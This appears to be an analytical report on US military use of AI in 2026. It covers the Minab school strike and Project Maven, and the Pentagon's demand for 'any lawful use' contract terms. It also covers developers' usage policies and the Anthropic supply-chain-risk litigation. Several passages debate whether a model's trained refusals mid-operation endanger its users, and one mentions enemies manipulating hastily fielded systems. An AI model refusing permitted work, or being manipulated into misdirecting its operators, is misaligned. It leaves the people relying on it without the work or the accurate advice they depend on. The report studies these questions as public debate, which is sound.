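The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), which carries the Associated Press investigation, gives the fullest account of the day. February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to pick up their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing across the country. One father collected his son, headed to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

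Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, but the Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the building. The investigative group Bellingcat had already identified a US Tomahawk missile in video of the attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

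Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and thought the true number was higher. Airwars later spent months matching names to open sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It estimates the total at between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Iranian state media's eventual figure was 168, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Some accounts from the spring give higher figures, including Klare's (more than 170) and the Asser Institute's (at least 175). The best-supported minimum is 157 because it is based on individual names. Iranian restrictions on reporting and the condition of many of the bodies make a final count difficult.

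President Donald Trump first blamed Iran and said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date for the Pentagon's report by October 26. Bloomberg reported that officials meant to hold the report back until after the midterm elections.

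### Did a language model contribute?

No published source shows that a language model contributed to the Minab strike. Claude was in Maven, unnamed sources reported that staff used Claude to suggest and rank targets in Iran, and other unnamed sources reported that Maven recommended the school site. It is therefore possible that Claude handled the entry for the school, but Maven could also have produced the recommendation with ordinary software that retrieved a record labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility" and matched it to the commander's priorities.

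If Claude did rank the site, it probably passed on an existing error rather than inventing one. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to a record that was not updated after the site changed. The public accounts of Minab can be explained without a hallucination. A language model with access to satellite images, maps and the school's online listing might have detected the discrepancy, but nobody has shown that the model in Maven had those sources or that anyone asked it to compare them.

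Retired general David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is consistent with Bloomberg's description of Maven as one input to a human process. It does not show how much that input mattered, because an officer can make the final decision while knowing nothing about the target except what appears on the screen.

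Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", therefore goes too far. His text lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian protection. Staff were also partly at fault for the AI failure, because they trusted the system to do a job it was not doing.

### What Central Command changed afterwards

The military responded to the strike by using more AI. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the rules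 for reviewing targets before a strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Erfan argues that the company's update fixed the same gap that investigators had found. These positions are compatible, since Maven may have worked as designed in February but been poorly suited to a command that expected it to catch old errors.

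The new checks address the Minab error directly. Software can easily detect when a building is listed as a naval facility in the database but as a school on a public map, and some targeting experts had asked for this kind of comparison. Still, Maven can only flag an entry in the authoritative databases, not correct it. If nobody updates the record, the next analyst will start from the same false description. Something similar happened in 2019, when an analyst found the truth but the file did not change.

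The changes could also reinforce the reliance on Maven to catch outdated intelligence that caused trouble before. Before Minab, some staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for such intelligence. It now does, so they have more reason to trust a target it doesn't flag. Whether that trust is justified depends on how many bad entries the system misses, a figure Central Command has not published. It is also unclear from descriptions of the upgrade whether a language model does the checking, although one would be well suited to comparing written reports for contradictions.

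### Early Maven in Somalia

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Airwars looked for evidence of this effect in an earlier campaign, and The Intercept published its analysis in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The analysis concerns Maven's computer vision, long before anyone connected a language model to the system.

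The method is a simple comparison. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Manson reports that Maven arrived at a base there in December 2017. The analysis sets the two years before that date against the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
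| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. Deaths per strike rose by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for around 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The earlier rate is based on only nine or so strikes with reported casualties, so a single incident with many deaths could shift it noticeably.

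Any of several other changes around the same time could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, the first Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Commanders lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The comparison has no control group, such as a similar campaign where the rules changed but Maven was absent, and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that proving AI's role in civilian harm is nearly impossible with the available data.

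The analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If it did, the benefit was too small to detect amid the other changes. Faster detection may also have led to more strikes, since finding more targets was one of the programme's goals.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The detection was correct, but it did not establish who was inside. A survivor named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

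### Which claims have support

The table sorts the main claims by the kind of evidence behind them. "Documented" means a named official, a published inquiry or an open record supports the claim.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maven contained Claude before the Pentagon replaced it | Documented | Statement by Emil Michael |
| US forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours | Documented | Cameron Stanley's sworn declaration |
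| Claude had a part in the Venezuela raid | Reported from unnamed sources | Wall Street Journal and Axios |
| Claude suggested and ranked targets in Iran | Reported from unnamed sources | Washington Post |
| Staff give chatbots target lists to rank | Unknown | An official described it as a possibility |
| A US strike hit the Minab school and killed at least 157 people | Documented | UN mission and Airwars |
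| The target database still listed the school as a military site | Reported from unnamed sources | Bloomberg and Los Angeles Times |
| Maven recommended the school site for attack | Reported from unnamed sources | Bloomberg |
| A language model contributed to the Minab strike | Unknown | No published evidence |
| Recorded civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived | Documented | Airwars' counts |
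| Maven caused that rise | Unknown | Rules on strikes changed at about the same time |

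## The case for military use limited only by law

On January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster and to stop accepting suppliers' limits on it. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is the bluntest official statement of the view that only the law should limit military use of AI.

Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one that the developer's usage policy forbids to other customers. The memorandum does not distinguish between office work and combat. Its seven priority projects include GenAI.mil and a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series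 of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has defended these terms in public, mostly during the contract dispute with Anthropic. His statements and the memorandum together make an argument with four premises:

1. Elected governments, not suppliers, decide how a country uses force.
2. Law and department policy already bind everyone who uses the software.
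3. A tool that might refuse to work in combat is a danger to the people relying on it.
4. Rivals will adopt military AI without waiting, so delay is also a risk.

The conclusion is that contracts should permit any lawful use and leave further limits to the government.

### Suppliers, refusals and rivals

Michael called it "not democratic" for a company to restrict military use and refused to let one "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He also objected on practical grounds. By his account in Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash*, Anthropic wanted to judge for itself any case outside its terms, and he answered that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department". An officer with a same-day deadline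 can't wait for a supplier to rule on an unforeseen case.

His argument is about who writes the rules, not whether there should be any. "We want guardrails," he told DefenseScoop, provided that they suit military work. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is developing procedures that allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk.

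The democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to direct military operations but weaker against one that declines to sell a particular service, because a government's right to choose its suppliers does not oblige any company to supply it. Anthropic's *Statement Department of War* concedes that choosing contractors is the department's prerogative. Michael's appeal to Congress is also incomplete, because Congress has passed very little on AI that only gives advice. Most of the specific rules are department policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

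Michael told a podcast in March that he needed a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*). He was talking about autonomous weapons, but a planning staff that depends on an AI assistant would also be in trouble if the assistant stopped working, whether because the company cut off access or because the model's training led it to decline a request.

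President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can block or disable a system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A lawful-use clause binds the company but does much less about a model's refusals, which come from its training. The department would have to test for these refusals or obtain a differently trained model.

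The premise about rivals explains the memorandum's tone. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Michael has pointed to China, which could give its own drones and underwater vehicles greater autonomy, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. Procurement notices for DeepSeek show that China's armed forces are buying language models. Competition is a reason to adopt AI, but it does not settle how much testing should come first. The memorandum contains no estimate of how much advantage the military would lose by testing for an extra month.

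### What Directive 3000.09 requires

When officials say that rules already exist, they usually mean Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Trump's memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

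The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that developers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised this ambiguity as a leftover from the 2012 version. The directive lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive.

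Several more concrete requirements support the rule. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand, and lawyers must review the weapon. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

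| System | Status under the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses and attacks its own targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a base | Autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt, but testing, training and legal review apply |
| Software that ranks targets for a staff | Outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon system | No |
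| Chatbot that summarises reports on a building | Outside the directive | No |

The last two rows follow from an exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator or to prioritise targets already selected, and Maven does similar work. A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of the artillery system that receives its fire orders. Even then, Maven would need testing but no senior review.

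Lawmakers do not seem to read the directive that way. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend it to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." It would not be a big change if the directive already covered such software.

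The directive is meant to stop weapons from hitting unintended targets. A cruise missile that flies to the coordinates an officer gave it has performed as required, even if the building there is a school. The error at Minab was in the description of the target, and any harm from an assistant's summary would also come from errors in that description.

The directive reproduces the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which require the department's AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. If the department applied this requirement to chatbots, it would be hard to meet with a general-purpose assistant, which is sold for almost any use. In his memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his directions, so the principles may now have less force.

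The existing limits on using AI for advice, then, fall mainly on people. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whether an officer learned about a building from a colleague or a chatbot. The department also has an instruction on civilian harm, number 3000.17, cited in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), but Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 people working on the subject.

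Trump's memorandum goes further than the directive in one respect, by calling for rigorous testing of all AI used in national security work. It gave officials until early October to submit standard testing methods. Those methods would help the officer in the invented compound case only if they covered omissions from summaries.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that began experimenting with Maven in August 2020. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed the case together in 2024. The corps's first test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, although the colonel who described it thought it showed "the art of the possible". By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003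 invasion of Iraq. Other headquarters followed quickly, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

The comparison measures staffing, and a hundredfold reduction would matter even if the true figure were much smaller. Some of the reduction probably came from changes other than AI, since networks became faster and far more imagery and mapping became digital in the 19 years between the two dates.

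Language models can have contributed little or nothing to the corps's results, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The corps benefited from software that put data in one place, recognised objects in images and let staff move targets through the approval steps on a screen. Its experience is good evidence for such software but does not show that a chatbot's summary of ten reports is safe to rely on.

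The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy or civilian harm, so it can't show whether the 20 people misdescribed more or fewer buildings than the 2,000 did. Clark points out that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. The ratio counts all 1,980 people no longer needed as savings. Some of them must have been copying coordinates between systems, which software can do without loss, but others may have been the ones who knew that a depot had closed.

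Large staffs do not always prevent mistaken strikes either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both despite elaborate procedures. A fair assessment would compare error rates with and without the software. Airwars's figures for Somalia are the closest public data to such a comparison, but they are inconclusive.

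### The analysts' conditional case

Emelia Probasco and her co-author at CSET want the armed forces to use decision-support systems well beyond targeting, for example to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. They approve of the orders to share data in Hegseth's memorandum. In both of the cases they study, the main obstacle is data kept in one unit's slides and spreadsheets, because software that cannot reach the data will give poor answers even with a good model.

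Their support depends on how the work is done. They recommend copying the XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers developed the system side by side, and building a community of experienced users. They also want the Pentagon's AI office to pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, with staff who know how industry and universities test such systems. Their goal is faster work with fewer people "while maintaining quality and human judgement".

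They disagree here with the official view, which treats speed as close to an end in itself. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles, although the wording could also mean removing obstacles to testing. Defense One (2026) also counted "responsible AI" among the blockers, but the memorandum covers that under a separate heading on ideology and usage policies.

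The corps took about two years to get from a disappointing test to a system its staff relied on. A command that receives each new model within 30 days of its release would have to repeat at least part of that learning several times a year.

One of the CSET recommendations fits poorly with the others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would deploy new tools to command centres during real operations so that users can develop good practice and engineers can get feedback. In ammunition supply, a mistake during this period would delay a delivery. But the air tasking cycle, their other example, includes developing targets, so users would be learning the tool's weaknesses while working on real targets.

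Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law. His trust makes sense for weapons, because a missile that misses embarrasses the military and may get its own troops killed, which gives commanders good reason to reject it. But a summary that omits a market looks like a good summary, and the strike that follows may be recorded as a success, so commanders get much less warning that an AI adviser is unreliable. Training might help them notice, though experiments on trained users have had mixed results.

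### Who judges what is lawful

How well a lawful-use clause works depends on the judgement of what is lawful, and the department judges its own conduct, usually in secret. Target files are classified. When reporters asked in 2023 about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The unpublished Minab investigation is a more recent example of this secrecy.

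Defenders can fairly answer that targeting was secret long before AI, and that a private company is no better placed to judge a strike it knows nothing about. Congress also receives some information in confidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and report every year until 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a further requirement to notify the committees of waivers.

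That is a reasonable answer for autonomous weapons, but it does not help with AI advice, because all of these duties concern the directive and the weapons it covers. The Pentagon could have a chatbot rank every target in a campaign without having to report it to Congress under any of these duties.

Department policy is also a weaker restraint than law, because the department can waive it. Hegseth's memorandum set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. On its face, that power could extend to most of the policies that officials cite when they say users are already bound. Trump's memorandum makes commanders accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but it does not mention the law of war by name. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing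 Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" even to the rights it lists.

### Speed and review

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Officials reply that faster software gives people more time to think. If a tool cuts a day's collation to a minute, staff can spend the rest of the day checking the result.

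Whether it does so depends on what commanders ask for. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 20 people handle 1,000 targets in a day, the output that one official described to Katrina Manson for US staff using Maven before it had language models. If each person works a twelve-hour shift and nobody checks anyone else's work, each target gets about 14 minutes. Having a colleague check each target as well would halve the time for each check. With the same software and 100 targets a day, the same staff could spend more than two hours on each. The staffing and output figures come from different settings, so no real headquarters need have worked at this pace. Still, the pace of the Iran campaign suggests that commanders there chose more targets over longer checks.

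In Gallego (2026), *Final Gallego Letter Directive 3000.09*, Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related worry about whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how changes to the directive might endanger US troops. His questions covered both weapons and systems that recommend targets. He warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke an incident that would make the United States lose access to foreign bases. Like Hegseth's defence of speed, this argument appeals to military advantage.

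Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and to set benchmarks for models' objectivity. It does not require them to measure harm to civilians, so a command that doubled both its targets and its mistakes could still do well on most of these measures.

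## The case for limits set by AI developers

When Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts in January 2026, Anthropic was already refusing it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions for them, but it would not drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and on what it called "lethal autonomous warfare". The disagreement led to a government ban and two lawsuits. The court records show why a developer might want to limit a military customer and how little it can do if the customer objects.

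### What the developers argue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael between December 2025 and March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from them in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei's main argument was that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not a challenge to the department's expertise in running operations. An engineer can warn that a bridge will not hold a tank without claiming authority over how the tank is used. Michael's complaint that companies should not dictate military policy is a weak response to such a warning.

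In a public statement on February 26, Amodei also argued that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic included lethal autonomous warfare among these uses because a mistake could be so grave. The claim is about present models, so better ones could make it obsolete.

On surveillance, he wrote that AI changes what a government can do with information about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Rules written when no agency had the staff to read everything it could lawfully collect may offer little protection once a model can read it all.

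Similar reasoning could apply to advice on targets. The law of war binds the officer who uses a chatbot, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover the chatbot. Anthropic does not seem to have pressed this point in the correspondence that Lin describes.

The company also told the court that abandoning its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That may explain its stubbornness, but people who do not share its values have no reason to defer to them. The claims about reliability are more useful in public argument because anyone with access to the model can test them.

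The argument that developers know their models best is weaker for military use. A developer knows how its model behaves in its own tests and in commercial use, but on a classified network, the officers using the model see failures that the developer may never hear about. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that one Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. The official's worry fell outside both uses that Anthropic refused.

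### How usage policies changed

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its model. Since 2024, the leading American developers have mostly loosened theirs for military customers.

OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that some national security work fit its mission. An officer who asked ChatGPT which building to bomb would still have broken the remaining rule on any ordinary reading, but one who asked for a summary of reports on that building might not have. The October 2025 version of the policy required OpenAI's approval for national security uses.

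OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after the government banned Anthropic, went much further. The extracts OpenAI published allow the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and from taking over other important decisions those rules reserve for a person. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety software, and employees with security clearances would be involved.

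The clause on weapons depends heavily on the Pentagon's own rules. Since Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons, the clause does not forbid them outright. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, which would keep a looser directive from weakening the clause later. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the arrangement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, but his criticism fits the published wording on weapons. The agreement permits advice on targets as long as a person makes the decisions that the rules reserve for people.

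Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. In June 2024, it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its ban on designing or using weapons. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans remained, but neither prevents an officer from asking Claude to rank targets for a commander to approve.

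In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a Chinese adaptation of Llama, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of the model. The exception covered US defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta later extended it to allied governments, leaving the ban formally in place for the armed forces least likely to obey it.

After the 2018 protests over Project Maven, Google pledged that it would not itself build weapons or other technology meant mainly to injure people or directly help others injure them. The pledge arguably did not cover a general-purpose assistant, since injury is not its main purpose, but it would have covered a version built for targeting. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security.

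xAI never had a comparable ban to remove. Its public policy tells users not to cause serious harm to human life or develop weapons of mass destruction, but does not exclude armed forces. In February 2026, it accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use terms for classified work.

| Developer and period | Main limit relevant to weapons | Does it bar advice on targets when a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until January 2024 | No military use | Yes |
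| OpenAI, public policy since then | No harming people, no developing or using weapons | Probably, if the request is openly about an attack |
| OpenAI, Pentagon agreement of 2026 | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | No |
| Anthropic, government exceptions of June 2024 | No designing or using weapons | Probably |
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms in January 2026 | No lethal autonomous warfare | No |
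| Meta, ordinary Llama users | No military use | Yes |
| Meta, US defence users since November 2024 | Exempt from the military ban | No |
| Google, 2018 to February 2025 | No building technology meant mainly to injure | Only for products built for that purpose |
| Google, since February 2025 | No specific pledge on weapons | No |
| xAI, public policy | No serious harm to human life | Unclear |
| xAI, Pentagon terms of 2026 | Lawful use | No |

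By the spring of 2026, a Pentagon officer could ask for advice on a target without breaking the known terms of any of these five companies. In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about the Minab school strike. He said he did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that if it had, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines.

His answer was candid, and it follows from the terms because a person approved the strike. It also shows how little the public dispute had to do with the danger that Minab exposed. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions, Central Command's officers could still have used Claude to rank a school that their database listed as a naval facility.

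### From contract to ban

Little in the government's earlier dealings with Anthropic suggested that it considered the company dangerous. A Pentagon security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, when the usage limits were already in place, the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". They then negotiated for months, mostly politely. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

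Michael said two incidents gave him grounds for distrust. One was a meeting on December 4, when Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department could call the company for an exception if one of its limits got in the way. Michael understood this as a demand that officers ask a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Lin treated it as an offer to make the limits more flexible. It may have been both, since a commander under attack would have little use for an exception that required a phone call.

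The other incident followed the January 3 raid in Venezuela. Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid, according to Defense One. An Anthropic executive then raised the subject with a contractor, which media reports identified as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

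Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the lawful-use clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

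Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Claude was still in Maven when the air campaign against Iran began the following day.

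Sources date the designation differently. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, dates it to February, when Hegseth announced it. The formal determination is dated March 3, and the appeals court used that date in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to that court that it received a notice on March 4 and the determination itself only on March 19. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, dates the ban to June, possibly because Hegseth refused to reconsider it on June 3.

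The formal legal determination was made on March 3. Hegseth's earlier announcement matters because it came before the analysis that was supposed to justify it. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated March 2, one business day after that announcement. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

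Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws. One, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

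Judge Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures on March 26 but left the department free to choose other suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic, however, feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

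On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The government's technical case had narrowed by then. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from future versions of the model. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once it is running on military systems. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining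 argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic to keep hidden changes out of new versions.

Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted that fear. Michael had still been trying to close a deal, and officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a fair concern about any supplier, but it is a better reason to buy from someone else than to call the supplier a potential saboteur.

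The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person", even one without a bad motive, may manipulate a product to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the department cannot keep old versions for ever. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

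Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deceptive, subversive conduct, which would not include a supplier openly enforcing its restrictions. She also warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a threat to national security.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and changes their behaviour between versions. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits ChatGPT and Grok just as well. If unpredictability and trained refusals are enough to make a supplier a risk, the department's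 trust determines which developers count as risks.

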